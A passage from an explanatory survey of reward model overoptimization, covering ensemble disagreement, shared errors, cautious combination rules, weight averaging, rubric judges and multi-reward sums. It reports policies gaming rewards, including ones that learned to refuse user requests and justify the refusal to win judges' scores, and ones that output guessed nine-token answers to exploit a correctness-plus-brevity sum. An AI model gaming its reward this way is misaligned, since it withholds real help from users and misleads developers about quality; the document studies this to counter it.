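Optimization can also lower the correlation between reward models' scores by removing differences between responses that the models agree on. Suppose the scores of two models have a common part with a variance of 1.5 across responses, and each model adds an unrelated part with a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the scores is then 1.5/2 = 0.75. Training makes nearly all responses long, well formatted and polite. If this reduces the variance of the common part to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, even though the models have not changed. If both models now overrate every response by 3 points, the rankings stay the same because every score rises equally.

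In the toy model, disagreement among the reward models reveals only a small part of the error. Suppose the developer trains a policy against Model 1 alone and checks it with three other models, with a² = b² = κ = 0.5 as before. At 16 nats, Model 1's average score has risen by 8 points and the other models' scores by 6, while true quality is back where it started. The 2-point gap comes from Model 1's idiosyncratic feature. The other 6 points are also error, but all four models share it, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal it.

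### Retraining the reward models as the policy moves

Developers can also collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and train new reward models on them. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers the same total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for every round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

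k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. Retraining does not affect the loss that α reflects. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

New comparisons can correct an error that averaging an ensemble cannot. If raters see ten lists in a row and start preferring the plain answer, every reward model trained on their choices will learn that lists are not always better. This works only if the raters do not share the models' bias. Even then, diminishing returns are likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but that the gains shrink with each round.

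*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reuses the original comparisons. After every k policy updates, it retrains the reward model with extra weight on the responses that the policy has become more likely to write. This method improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting cannot add information about kinds of response missing from the comparisons.

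### Tests on newer models

Research from 2026 repeats parts of these experiments with more recent models, though most of it does not test ensembles.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gold score reachable with best-of-n or an idealized form of reinforcement learning grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest models, log M fitted almost equally well.

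Their theory also sets a ceiling. If true quality follows a bell curve with variance 1, no policy with a KL budget of K can gain more than

√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second term in the bracket from 7.1 to 13.3. The ceiling holds for any method of learning from the comparisons, so averaging more reward models trained on the same data can't lift it. The theory does assume that the qualities of different responses are unrelated, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to another.

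Afrin and Shihab tested averaging with five judges, choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging all five judges overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than using a single judge did, and the chosen answer was correct 2.8 percentage points more often. The policy solved only 3% of problems, so the gain may not be typical. They also ran a pilot of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With three training seeds, the pilot was too small to show whether their method helped. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that direct preference optimization also degrades at high KL divergence.

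In Wang's maths experiments, scores and quality diverged almost from the start. Wang trained two policies against various judges, in 12 combinations, without a KL penalty. No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any point in training. With the smaller policy and a judge of 1 billion parameters, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training the larger policy on the correct answers with the same settings raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. Many of the accepted wrong solutions were fluent, including one that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

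Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring and others did not. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree on ordinary responses, but they had very different effects on the policies trained against them. Training against the judges that did not reason raised the scores those judges gave and lowered the gold judge's scores, as in the 2022 experiments. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored highly with the gold judge.

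The high scores were misleading, because the policies had learned to refuse the user's request and argue that the refusal was justified. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also rated such responses highly. On a creative writing test, it preferred the responses of one 8-billion-parameter policy to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The three judges were not independent, since the small one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and OpenAI had built both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Averaging their scores would still have rewarded the refusals.

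## Why agreement between reward models does not show they are right

Several reward models can give a response nearly the same score and all be wrong, because models that make the same mistake still agree. Close agreement shows only that the errors specific to each model are similar on that response, and usually small. Most of the rules that developers use to combine scores more cautiously than a plain average does have the same limit.

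### Disagreement and the error of the average

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement on a response by the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean R:

D = [(r₁ − R)² + … + (r_J − R)²]/J

Every score and R contain q and c in full, so q and c cancel in each bracket, leaving the difference between u_j and the average of the idiosyncratic errors. Disagreement therefore measures neither the quality of the response nor the shared error.

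The size of D follows from a general fact about averages. For any J numbers, the average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their average squared distance from it. Applied to the errors e_j, this means that the models' average squared error is D plus the squared error of the ensemble. The first averages σ² and the last averages v, so

expected D = σ² − v = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

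Each model's error variance thus splits into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that stays in the averaged score. For four models with σ² = 1:

| Error correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the averaged error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At a correlation of 1, the four models agree exactly on every response, and the average is as inaccurate as any one of them.

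The reward models agree equally closely on two of the answers about the wine stain, but their average is right for only one. They scored the padded advice 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4, and the concise advice 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, so D is 0.007 for both. The average overrates the padded advice by 1.3 points and gets the concise advice exactly right. The models disagree much more about the off-topic history, where D is 1.63, but the average is closer to the truth there than on the padded advice.

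If the idiosyncratic errors follow a bell curve with the same variance on every response, D does not help predict the error of the average on a particular response, because the mean and the spread of independent draws from one bell curve are unrelated. D becomes useful when b² differs between responses, for instance because the models were trained on few responses of some kind. A high D then indicates that the idiosyncratic part of the averaged error is likely to be large. If shared errors are also larger on those responses, D is an indirect sign of them too.

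D also includes any constant that a model adds to the score of every response to a prompt, although such constants don't affect which response is chosen. If one of four models adds 2 points to every response, D rises by 0.75 on average.

### How well disagreement predicts error in practice

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble identifies the comparisons a reward model would learn most from. They built ensembles from a single pretrained model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new random final layer and its own random half of the human comparisons between summaries. From every 16 unlabelled comparisons, they got a label for the one on which the members' predictions varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these comparisons were no more accurate than ones trained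 on randomly chosen comparisons.

Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of 3 models and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

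Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They tested only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat. The correlation was still rising with ensemble size, and they suggest that thousands of models might be enough. More models would give a better estimate of b² on each response, but no number of them would reveal c. Gleave and Irving also treated the human raters' habits as correct, so their test left out one source of shared error.

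Afrin and Shihab also tested disagreement in a pilot of direct preference optimization. They trained one policy on the prompts with the most disagreement and another on random prompts. The first did slightly better under an outside judge with all three training seeds, by 0.023 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Perhaps a cleverer statistic than D could detect shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless the developer assumes something more about the errors. Take any quantity h that differs from response to response and averages zero over the policy's responses to a prompt. Add h to the quality of each response and subtract it from every model's error:

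r_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

The two h's cancel, so the scores don't change. The new errors still average zero, as they must by definition. The developer now has two explanations that fit the scores exactly but give different values for the quality of each response and the size of the shared error.

Since h can be anything, the accounts can differ by any amount. If h = c, quality is q + c and the shared error is zero, so the models' errors are unrelated and averaging enough models brings v as close to zero as the developer wants. If h = −q, with quality measured from its average for the prompt, all responses are equally good and everything the models agree on is shared error. The scores are the same under both accounts, so any statistic computed from them is also the same.

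In the wine-stain example, the models' scores are consistent with a person finding the padded advice worth either 0.2 points or 1.5. We can't use the correlation between scores to tell whether the models share an error, either. If quality has a variance of 1 and a² = b² = 0.5, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.75. They would have the same correlation if quality had a variance of 1.5 and the models shared no error.

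A developer therefore needs either a measure of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how errors differ from quality.

### Comparing the ensemble with outside judges

Suppose an outside judge, which is rarely perfect, gives a response the score q + g, where g is the judge's own error, unrelated to the reward models' errors and with variance γ². A developer who subtracts this score from each model's score gets e_j − g instead of e_j. Because the same g is in every model's apparent error, it looks exactly like a shared error. It raises the variance of each apparent error and the covariance of every pair by γ². With four models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a judge with γ² = 0.5 raises the apparent correlation from 0.5 to 0.67 and the apparent v from 0.625 to 1.125. Disagreement doesn't change, because g cancels just as q does.

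Two outside judges with unrelated errors g and g′ solve this problem. The developer measures model j against one judge and model k against the other, then averages the product

(e_j − g)(e_k − g′) = e_j e_k − e_j g′ − g e_k + g g′

If the judges' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, the last three terms average zero. The first term averages to the true covariance. Afrin and Shihab checked this on 200,000 simulated errors with a true v of 0.625. As γ² rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one judge rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two judges stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

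The method depends on the judges being independent. The estimate leaves out any error that the judges share with the reward models, and the same happens with labels from the raters who supplied the training comparisons. If the judges all make an error that the reward models don't, the ensemble looks worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend judges that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the answer and a separate reward model.

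Two reward models from different families are not necessarily independent. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, a Llama-based model and a Mistral-based model ranked answers to maths problems with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so one model tended to rank higher the responses that the other ranked lower. On the maths problems, the chosen answer fell short of the best available one by 3.8 points on one model's scores and 6.1 on the other's.

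Estimating shared error well enough to guarantee anything also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab use two outside judges to derive an upper limit on the variance of the ensemble's error. They tested this limit on maths problems, with the correct answers as one judge. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The guarantee was useless in all 855 combinations of models, rules and search sizes, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

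### Assuming that quality is what judges share most

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead makes an assumption about the errors. It models each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and a few confounders, which are hidden influences such as length or style that affect several judges at once. The judges may respond to each confounder to different degrees, which makes it possible to separate true quality from the confounders.

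For example, suppose Judge 1 overrates long answers by c and Judge 2 overrates them by only c/2. Twice Judge 2's score minus Judge 1's score is

2(q + c/2) − (q + c) = q

so the length error disappears. The price is more idiosyncratic error, because this combination has an idiosyncratic variance of 5b², compared with b²/2 for the plain average. With only these two judges, it is worth using if the variance of c is more than eight times b². If both judges overrated long answers equally, no combination would cancel c without also cancelling q.

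One version of the method, CARE-SVD, uses only the judges' scores to estimate how they vary together. It breaks this shared variation into directions, treats the strongest one as quality and weights the judges accordingly. This assumes that quality moves the judges' scores together more than any confounder does. The assumption could fail when the responses are all about equally good but differ greatly in length, which can happen after a lot of optimization. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of responses rated by people, which again relies on an outside judge.

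They tested their methods with 11 to 20 judges on public datasets. CARE-SVD had the smallest error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings, on average 17% lower than the error of the plain average. Results were mixed on six datasets that required choosing between two options.

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
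| PKU-Better | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-SVD was less accurate than the plain average on three of the six. CARE-Tensor, which uses groups of judges whose errors are roughly independent, beat the average on all six. Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on answers that contain only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase, which judges often accept as correct. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor still accepted four of the six kinds of empty answer between 37% and 50% of the time. These tests used fixed sets of responses, so they don't show how well the methods work when a policy is optimized against them.

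### Cautious rules

Many developers use simpler rules, which need neither an outside judge nor a model of the errors. They take the lowest of the J scores, or the median, or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance of the scores from their mean. The idea is to distrust a response that only some of the models like. Substituting r_j = q + c + u_j gives

minimum = q + c + (smallest u_j)

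median = q + c + (median u_j)

mean − k × standard deviation = q + c + (average u_j) − k × (standard deviation of the u_j)

and the rule with the variance has the same form as the last. Adding one number to every score adds the same number to their minimum, median and mean, and doesn't change their standard deviation or variance. The shared error therefore passes through each rule at full size, and only the idiosyncratic part changes.

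| Rule | Off-topic history | Padded advice | Concise advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Median | −0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean − variance | −1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The padded advice scores 0.5 points higher than the concise advice under every rule. None of these rules would have penalized the lists that all the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment favoured.

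The rules handle rare, very large idiosyncratic errors well, while averaging handles them badly. The minimum of J scores is far too high only if all J idiosyncratic errors are large at once. If the errors are independent and each exceeds t with probability C·t^(−α), this happens with probability (C·t^(−α))^J. With four models and α = 3, the error of the minimum therefore has a tail exponent of 12, while the error of the average still has an exponent of 3. If one of eight models overrates a strange response by 80 points, the average rises by 10, the minimum and the median do not change, and the mean minus one standard deviation falls by about 16.

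When errors follow a bell curve, taking the lowest of the models' scores gives a noisier result than averaging them. For four independent errors, each with variance b², the smallest has a variance of 0.49b², compared with 0.25b² for their average. If the four models' errors instead have variance σ² = 1 and correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.75 under the minimum and 0.625 under the average. Taking the minimum also means that a good response gets a low combined score if even one model wrongly scores it low.

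### Experiments in which caution helped

The best results for cautious rules come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. Each ensemble had five small reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed for the final layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement among human raters, the researchers also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed at random.

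In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and by about 75% with the reversed labels. Ensembles that used the minimum score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, showed no overoptimization even with the reversed labels, but those that used the plain average did.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell significantly. When the policy was trained against the plain average of five models with clean labels, the variance among their scores nearly tripled, which suggests that the policy was exploiting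 the errors of individual models. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average largely prevented this.

These experiments may overstate how well the rules work in practice, because most of the errors they produce are probably idiosyncratic. Randomly reversed labels imitate raters' occasional mistakes but not their consistent biases. They weaken every preference equally, and each model memorizes them in its own way. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, any bias in the gold model also counted as quality. Errors that the five models shared may explain the overoptimization that remained without a KL penalty. The researchers call for tests on other datasets, with larger models, and with reward models that developers retrain during training.

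### Averaging the models' weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, then average their parameters instead of their scores to make a single network. This works only because the shared starting point keeps the networks similar. The result takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

Their theory explains how averaging the networks' weights differs from averaging their scores. Suppose a reward model detects features of a response in one layer and turns them into a score in the next, and that each training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs multiplies the feature's effect by p. Averaging the networks' weights multiplies it by p², because the two layers are averaged separately and each contributes a factor of p. A feature that one run in ten learns therefore keeps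 0.1 of its effect when scores are averaged and 0.01 when weights are averaged, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full effect in both cases.

Averaging the weights of several reward models suppresses the quirks of individual runs, including reversed labels that only some runs memorize. Ramé and colleagues argue that what remains is more likely to reflect real quality. But a length bonus that every run learns also stays at full strength, so it makes up a larger share of the score than it did before averaging.

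Ramé and colleagues tested averaging the weights of reward models on summarization, with a large language model supplying the preference labels. A policy trained against the averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging weights also beat averaging scores with two models and with 25% of the labels reversed, but they didn't average the scores of more than two models because of the computation required. The language model that judged the policies had also labelled the training data, so the comparisons couldn't reveal its biases. As measured by a separate, larger reward model, quality rose and then collapsed during reinforcement learning. Averaging the weights of more models delayed the collapse, but ten models did not reach a higher peak than six.

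### A direct comparison of the rules

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining the models in their test, which used five reward models and 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. They used other problems to tune the combination rules and choose the best single model. Because the correct answers were known, a wrong answer counted as wrong even if the models agreed in scoring it highly.

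| Rule | Correct answers out of 120 | Share correct, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 | 7.5% (3.3 to 12.5) |
| CARE-SVD | 11 | 9.2% (4.2 to 14.2) |
| Plain mean | 12 | 10.0% (5.0 to 15.8) |
| Minimum | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Mean − multiple of standard deviation | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |
| Weights based on error covariance | 13 | 10.8% (5.8 to 16.7) |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean, and the best ones solved only one more problem. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer to 44 of the 120 problems. CARE-SVD solved 0.8 percentage points fewer problems than the mean (95% interval for the difference, −5.0 to 3.3), and the single model solved 2.5 points fewer (−6.7 to 0.8). Every rule except covariance weighting overstated the quality of its chosen answers more than the mean did.

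Using five models instead of one gave a gain of 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The overstatement fell by 0.107 points, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139.

An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a separate reward model and also found that adding models reduced overstatement more than it improved selection. Going from one model to four, drawn from three families, cut the overstatement by 33% with one policy and 46% with another, but cut the shortfall from the best available response by only 10% and 16%. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab treat these figures as descriptive, because the audit changed which models were in the ensemble as well as how many.

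The comparison of six rules covers only one task and one weak policy. With 120 problems, the test could also miss a difference of several percentage points between rules. Best-of-32 is only about 2.5 nats of optimization, so very large idiosyncratic errors had less chance to appear than at the 8.4 nats where the minimum and the variance penalty did so well.

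## Adding scores for different qualities

The members of an ensemble all measure the same quality, so adding their scores adds up that quality along with their shared error. But if the scores measure different qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and tone, and all include an undeserved bonus for length, the bonus grows faster than the true differences between responses as a developer adds more scores.

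### How a small shared error grows in the sum

Let q₁ to q_J be J different qualities of a response. Suppose that they vary independently across responses, each with variance 1, and that the developer cares about them equally. Score number j is

r_j = q_j + c + u_j

where c is an undeserved bonus that every score gives for the same thing, such as length. As before, c has variance a² and each idiosyncratic error u_j has variance b². The sum of the scores is

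(q₁ + … + q_J) + J × c + (u₁ + … + u_J)

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the qualities contribute J to the variance of the sum and the idiosyncratic errors contribute Jb². The bonus is the same number in every score, so adding J scores multiplies it by J and its variance by J². The share of the sum's variance that comes from true quality is therefore

J/(J + J²a² + Jb²) = 1/(1 + Ja² + b²)

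In an ensemble, q is also the same in every score, so it contributes J² to the variance of the sum. Its share of that variance is 1/(1 + a² + b²/J), which rises with J towards 1/(1 + a²). The table uses a² = 0.1 and b² = 0.5.

| Scores added | Ensemble: share from true quality | Different qualities: share from true quality | Different qualities: share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
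| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Length explains only 6% of the variance of any one score, so a developer who checked the scores one by one might well overlook it. In the sum of 20 scores, length explains 57% of the variance, twice as much as all 20 qualities together. In the KL-budget toy model, a policy would divide its KL divergence between quality, length and idiosyncratic features in the same proportions.

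The effect appears even in best-of-16 sampling. If the bonus is proportional to length and all the quantities are normally distributed, the response with the highest sum of 20 scores is on average 1.34 standard deviations longer than a typical response, but only 0.21 standard deviations better on each of the 20 qualities. With error-free scores, the selected response would be 0.39 standard deviations better on each.

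Measuring more qualities can still help despite the falling share, as long as the extra length does no harm of its own. If all 20 qualities matter, choosing the best of 16 responses by the sum of ten scores improves total quality by 3.5 points out of a possible 7.9, and choosing by the sum of all 20 improves it by 4.2.

### When the qualities are correlated

Real qualities are seldom independent. A writer who gets the facts right often explains them clearly too. Let φ be the correlation between any two of the qualities. By the same calculation as for correlated errors, the variance of their sum is J + J(J − 1)φ, and the share from true quality becomes

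(1 + (J − 1)φ)/(1 + (J − 1)φ + Ja² + b²)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by J and letting J grow gives the limit φ/(φ + a²). With a² = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 for φ = 0.1 and 0.75 for φ = 0.3. The limit is zero for independent qualities (φ = 0) and equals the ensemble's plateau for φ = 1.

The share starts at 0.63 for a single score, so adding scores lowers it when φ is 0.1 and raises it when φ is 0.3. To see where the change comes, compare the variance of the average quality with the variance of the average error:

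quality: φ + (1 − φ)/J

error: σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The two expressions have the same form, so adding scores shrinks the error by a larger factor than the quality only if ρ is smaller than φ. The share of true quality therefore rises only when the errors are less correlated than the qualities. In the example, ρ is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The members of an ensemble all score the same quality, so φ is 1 and adding their scores raises the share of true quality unless their errors are identical.

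The true share is lower when the qualities being added conflict, because the real differences partly cancel in the sum and the errors do not. If thoroughness and brevity have a correlation of −0.5, the true share for the sum of their scores is 0.42, compared with 0.59 if they were independent.

A developer can't estimate φ from the scores alone because they don't separate quality from shared error. Measuring φ requires outside labels for each quality, as measuring ρ does. φ may also change during training, for instance if a policy learns to write clearly about things that are false.

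### Rubrics that one judge scores

The assumption that every score gives the same bonus closely fits a common practice. To score open-ended answers, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the correct drug" or "explains the side effects". One language model then judges every criterion, and the sum of its verdicts becomes the reward. Any bias in that judge can affect every criterion.

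Psychologists call one such habit the halo effect, in which a rater who likes one quality of a person or an essay also rates the other qualities more highly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that scored several traits of each essay. After a fitted rating model had explained what it could of the correlation between traits, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the language models. For trained human raters, it ranged from near zero on one set of essays to 0.26. Language models thus seem to share errors across criteria about as much as the people who are more prone to the halo effect.

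If the errors on different rubric criteria also had a correlation of 0.26, adding criteria would raise the true share only where the underlying qualities correlated above 0.26. The 0.26 figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from essay marking and some of the leftover correlation may be real quality that the rating model missed.

Developers can ask the judge about one criterion at a time, which can stop a verdict on one criterion from influencing the next (a halo effect). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs, following earlier work that recommends it for this reason. But the same model still judges the same answer each time, and if it is biased toward long answers, that bias can affect its verdict on every criterion.

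Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge evaluated 10 fixed solutions 10 times each, and its repeated verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. The reward is therefore stable, but nearly all of the judge's mistakes recur, so averaging the repeats would remove almost none of them. The verdicts were still informative, since solutions with correct final answers satisfied more of the criteria.

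Criteria can also overlap. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam scoring to estimate an answer's quality from all the verdicts, then checks whether pairs of criteria agree more than that quality explains. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that did was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance. This excess is modest, but the method could miss a habit that affects all criteria equally, because it would count the habit as quality.

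*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends removing redundant criteria and giving less weight to strongly correlated ones, so that one aspect of a response does not count several times. This works less well when criteria correlate because they are noisy measures of the same important quality, since their errors would then partly cancel. The verdicts alone do not show whether criteria correlate for this reason or because they are redundant.

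### Qualities that no score measures

Suppose the developer also cares about another quality, q₀, such as whether an answer warns of risks, but none of the J scores depends on it. The developer wants q₀ + q₁ + … + q_J, but no weighted sum of the scores includes q₀. The same thing can happen in an ensemble whose members are all meant to score overall quality. If no member's score depends on q₀, the shared error c includes −q₀, and averaging more such members does not remove it.

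Omitting a quality q₀ from the scores does little harm if q₀ is unrelated to everything they reward. Selecting for high scores then leaves q₀ at its usual average, and the developer only misses a chance to improve it. Omitting q₀ is harmful when a response can score higher by giving up some of it. For example, in a response limited to 300 words, every sentence of warning takes the place of one that could earn points.

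Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this conflict in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives an AI system an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The objective measures the attributes it includes without error.

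They first prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being start at 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the objective keeps rising. The total of all four values first rises to 20, when each is at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue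 and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

The loss in this example is limited because the floors are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Optimizing any increasing objective that omits an attribute then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Under some technical assumptions, it is enough that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the one before, and that this added value shrinks towards zero.

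The theorem describes unlimited optimization, so it does not determine how soon a language model trained with a KL penalty would reach the decline. But it shows that the decline can happen without any noise in the scores. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the decline. If the system can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, every gain in a suitably designed objective is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can replace the objective at regular intervals, each time mentioning the attributes that currently matter most relative to their resource use. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

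### Components that stop helping at different points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when optimizing a component can start to hurt. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, and scored its lines with two components. One, METEOR, measures how closely the words and phrasing match the line a person wrote. The other checks whether the new line has the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question or giving information.

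Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on one component at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. This score was the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the human line and three of diversity. They call the component's value at the score's peak its proxy point. They chose measures for which the decline would occur, so the decline is not evidence about what people would prefer.

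If lines with a high METEOR score also tend to match the intent, training on METEOR raises the intent score too, possibly past its proxy point. To look for this, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both components. The surface's highest point was not at the proxy points of the two components taken separately. They conclude that correlation between components moves the proxy points, but they did not vary the correlation, and no run reached the predicted peak.

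Their training method sets a target for each component, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, instead of a fixed weight. Training aims to keep the policy as close as possible to the base policy while meeting both targets. During training, an algorithm raises a component's weight when its score is below the target and lowers it, possibly below zero, when the score is above.

This method gave better evaluation scores than a weighted sum with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked the fixed weights from ten trial runs. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Lowering the targets by 10% sped up early gains but reduced the final score, and raising them by 10% led to worse results. Targets that took both components into account worked better than the separate proxy points.

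The main advantage of a target is probably that, unlike a fixed weight, it does not have to suit a particular length of training. The method still needs an outside evaluation to find the targets, and the evidence comes from one small model with two components.

### Failure when every score is right

A sum of scores can fail even when each score is accurate and no quality is left unscored. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with two scores. One was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and the other was 1 if the response was shorter than 200 tokens and 0 otherwise. Correct solutions shorter than 200 tokens existed, so a response could score 1 on both.

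The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of test problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness + brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
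| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the plain sum, the model stopped solving problems and wrote a guessed number in an answer template. A smaller model trained on the same sum gave 1 as the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, but the correct remainder is 4.

This failure can occur even when the scores contain no errors. A policy that always guesses in nine tokens and is right a fifth of the time earns 1.2 points per response, while a policy that solves 63% of the problems at full length earns 0.63. The guessing policy ranks higher because of how the sum is defined, so averaging in more correctness checkers would not change the ranking. In the earlier cases, the scores misjudged the responses. Here the sum gave correctness less weight than the developer wanted, and training favored the easier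 way to earn points.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified version of this situation. A policy chooses among three kinds of response. A useless response earns nothing. A short response always earns the point for brevity and is correct with probability η. A careful response earns both points with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the point for correctness alone with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p. The average sum is 1 + η for a short response and 2η + (1 − η)p for a careful one, so the short response leads by

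(1 − η)(1 − p)

This is positive unless η or p is 1. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.9, careful responses are correct 91% of the time and short ones 10%, yet the short ones score higher, 1.10 to 1.01.

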